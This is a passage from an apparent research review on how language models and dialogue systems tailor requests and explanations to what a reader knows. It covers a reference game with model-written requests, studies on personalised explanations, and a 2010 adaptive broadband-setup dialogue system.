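In a follow-up, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the requests. Each model received the same task information as a human speaker and wrote one request per layout, 24 in all. Seventy people read them, half with the reference information and half without, for a total of 560 rounds. Each person saw only one model's requests.

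| Speaker | Informed listeners | Uninformed listeners | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.3% | 51.0% | 26 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.8% | 63.5% | 7 points |
| All three | 73.9% | 57.5% | 16 points |

The smallest model had the narrowest gap, but each percentage is based on 11 or 12 people. Even if every round is treated as independent, the gaps for Sonnet and Haiku differ by only about two standard errors, so the ranking could change in another sample.

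Uninformed listeners did better with the models' requests than with unmatched human requests in all four tasks, by 5 points in object retrieval and 17 in hardware repair. Overall, the models' requests scored 57.5%, well above the 47.9% for unmatched human requests but slightly below the 60.1% for matched ones.

Neither comparison shows that replacing a human speaker with a model changes the outcome. The two sets of results came from different groups of listeners at different times, and parts of the procedure also differed. People wrote hundreds of requests, while the models wrote 24 and made no repeated attempts that would show how much a model's requests vary. A fair test would randomly assign listeners to human or model requests within a single study.

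The models' results also cast some doubt on the idea that exploration closes the gap between informed and uninformed listeners. The gap was widest in object retrieval, at 21 points, although that task had the smallest gap when humans wrote the requests. It was narrowest in teleoperation, at 11 points. Even informed listeners found the object only 63% of the time, so the requests may have left out information that listeners could not get by exploring.

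Each model wrote a single request per layout, which both kinds of listener read. The study therefore measures how well a model's general-purpose request works when the listener lacks information, not whether the model would change its request if told that the listener had no part names. The game could be used for the two-by-two test of this if each model wrote a separate request for each kind of listener.

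### Telling a model who its reader is

Language models can make texts easier for people to understand. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) tested 4,563 people on 31 specialist texts, and those who read a model's simplified version scored 3.9 percentage points higher on comprehension questions. *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* found that both the general public and healthcare students understood a hospital letter better when a model had rewritten it. In neither study did the model tailor the text to one group of readers.

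Instructions to write for a particular reader don't always produce a suitable text. In *ELI-Why*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to answer "why" questions for readers with an elementary school, high school or graduate education. People who didn't know the intended level then judged which level each answer suited. Their judgments matched the intended level about half of the time, compared with 79% for answers the researchers had collected from the web. Most of GPT-4's answers seemed to suit high school readers, whatever level the prompt specified. This version of GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may follow such instructions better.

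That study relied on judgments of suitability, which can differ from what readers learn. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, had models explain a strategy for finding faults in electrical circuits. Other models rated these explanations above hand-written templates, but people who studied the models' explanations did no better afterwards than people who studied alone.

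Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, scored readers by their performance. Thirteen users of a company's software answered exam questions about it, with an AI assistant to consult. Each had ten minutes for one set of eight questions with the ordinary assistant, and ten for another set with an assistant that knew their level of expertise. The prompt called for simple, step-by-step answers for novices and short, technical ones for experts. The scores cover the questions on which people consulted the assistant:

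| Users | Ordinary assistant | Assistant told the user's level |
|---|---|---|
| Five novices | 49.2% | 56.0% |
| Four intermediates | 56.3% | 51.3% |
| Four experts | 68.3% | 74.2% |

Novices gained 7 points and experts gained 6, so the gap between them hardly changed. With eight questions in a set, the novices' gain is only about three more right answers among five people. The longer answers may also have been a burden under time pressure. When four of the novices later compared answers at their own pace, they found the adapted ones easier to understand 86% of the time.

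The assistant based each person's expertise level on their job and experience. The researchers had hoped that a later version could infer it from the wording of questions, because experts in an earlier sample had written longer questions with more jargon. But during the exam, novices often copied the exam questions, so they looked like experts. A system that judged by wording would have given these novices the shortest and most technical answers.

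A model can also respond to a specific mistake. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) gave three practice problems to 400 adults who couldn't write an equation for a fencing problem. After a wrong answer, some people saw a standard explanation, while others also saw a few sentences from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash explaining their particular error. The researchers found no reliable difference between the two groups on the test that followed. The personal explanation may have added little that people couldn't work out for themselves from the standard one.

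A third group discussed their errors with the model, which asked questions without giving the answer. In a problem about a 500-foot fence with a 10-foot gate in one side, one person left out that whole side and wrote x + 2y = 500. The model asked whether the gate took up the entire side, and the person corrected the equation to 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. This group scored 9 points higher on problems like those they had practised than the two groups that only read explanations, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.048). The conversations also took nearly twice as long, so part of the benefit probably came from extra practice rather than better wording.

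Other experiments have found that personalised text helps. In *Learning in Context* (2025), students who studied material personalised by a model did better on a knowledge test than students who studied standard material. Munduku and Negre (2026), in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, personalised only the order of six sentences that explained a recommendation. They profiled 122 people by recording which kinds of information each person had mentioned and emphasised in earlier written answers. When a language model used a person's profile to order the sentences, 73.0% of answers about the content were correct, compared with 63.9% when the order was based on everyone else's profiles. When a simple rule used the person's profile instead, 86.5% were correct.

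The same experiment included a control that the others lack, in which some explanations applied the rule to another person's profile. Comprehension fell to 66.0% with those explanations, so the rule helped because it fit the particular reader, not because it produced a generally better order. But the profiles describe what people pay attention to, not what they don't know. The experiments on missing knowledge never gave informed readers the versions written for novices, so their results can't distinguish the effect of adaptation from the effect of clearer text.

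### A system that worked out which words its user knew

An older system started with no information about its user and had to discover which words the person knew. Janarthanam and Lemon (2010), in *Learning to Adapt to Unknown Users*, trained it to talk people through setting up a home broadband connection. For each of thirteen objects, it could use a technical name or a plain description, such as "the broadband filter" or "the small white box".

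The system recorded whether the user knew, didn't know, or might know each technical name. All thirteen names started as "might know". If the user asked what a name meant, the record changed to "doesn't know", and if the user carried out the instruction, it changed to "knows". The system assumed that everyone could follow a description, so using one gave it no information about the user. To learn whether a user knew a technical name, it had to use the name and risk the user not understanding it, just as the speaker in the bird game had to risk losing some practice games.

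The reward measured how often the system chose the right kind of expression for what the user knew at the start:

adaptation accuracy = (1/N) Σ (suitable expressions for object r / all mentions of r)

The sum runs over the N objects in the conversation. Suppose a user knows "ethernet cable" but not "broadband filter". If the system uses the cable's name both times it mentions it, and uses the filter's name once and its description three times, it scores 1 for the cable and 0.75 for the filter, or 87.5% on average. Using the filter's name was the wrong choice for this user, but it may have been worth making because it revealed that the user didn't know the term.

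The system learned from about 5,000 simulated conversations with novices, who knew one of the thirteen names, intermediate users, who knew seven, and experts, who knew them all. The researchers based the simulated users on a small set of recorded conversations in which a system had used only names or only descriptions. The gaps in users' knowledge followed a pattern, so the system could infer several gaps from one question. For example, when a user asked about the ethernet cable, the system switched to descriptions for the ethernet light and socket as well.

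In *Adaptive Referring Expression Generation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2010), Janarthanam and Lemon then tested it on 36 students. A person listened to the students and told the system what they meant, and the system chose its own expressions. For comparison, some students used a version that always tried the technical name first. If the student asked, it switched to a description for that object only.

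| | Technical name first | Trained system |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation accuracy | 63.9% | 84.7% |
| Correct connections at the end | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Minutes taken | 7.9 | 7.0 |

In this experiment, unlike most of the recent ones, the speaker finds out what a person doesn't know, changes its words in response, and gets better results from that person. Students also rated the objects easier to identify, though their other ratings hardly differed. The system had an advantage over the speakers in the robot game because its users could ask for clarification, and it relied mainly on those questions to judge what they knew. Its task was also simpler, because it only had to choose between two ready-made expressions.

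Descriptions may have helped all the students, but the study did not report results separately for students who knew more or fewer names. It also did not test a system that always used descriptions. In the earlier simulations, such a system finished faster than the trained one, in 7.4 minutes against 8.1, but scored only 46% on adaptation accuracy because the measure counts a description as a mistake whenever the user knows the name. A real user who knows the name "broadband filter" could presumably still find it if told to look for the small white box.
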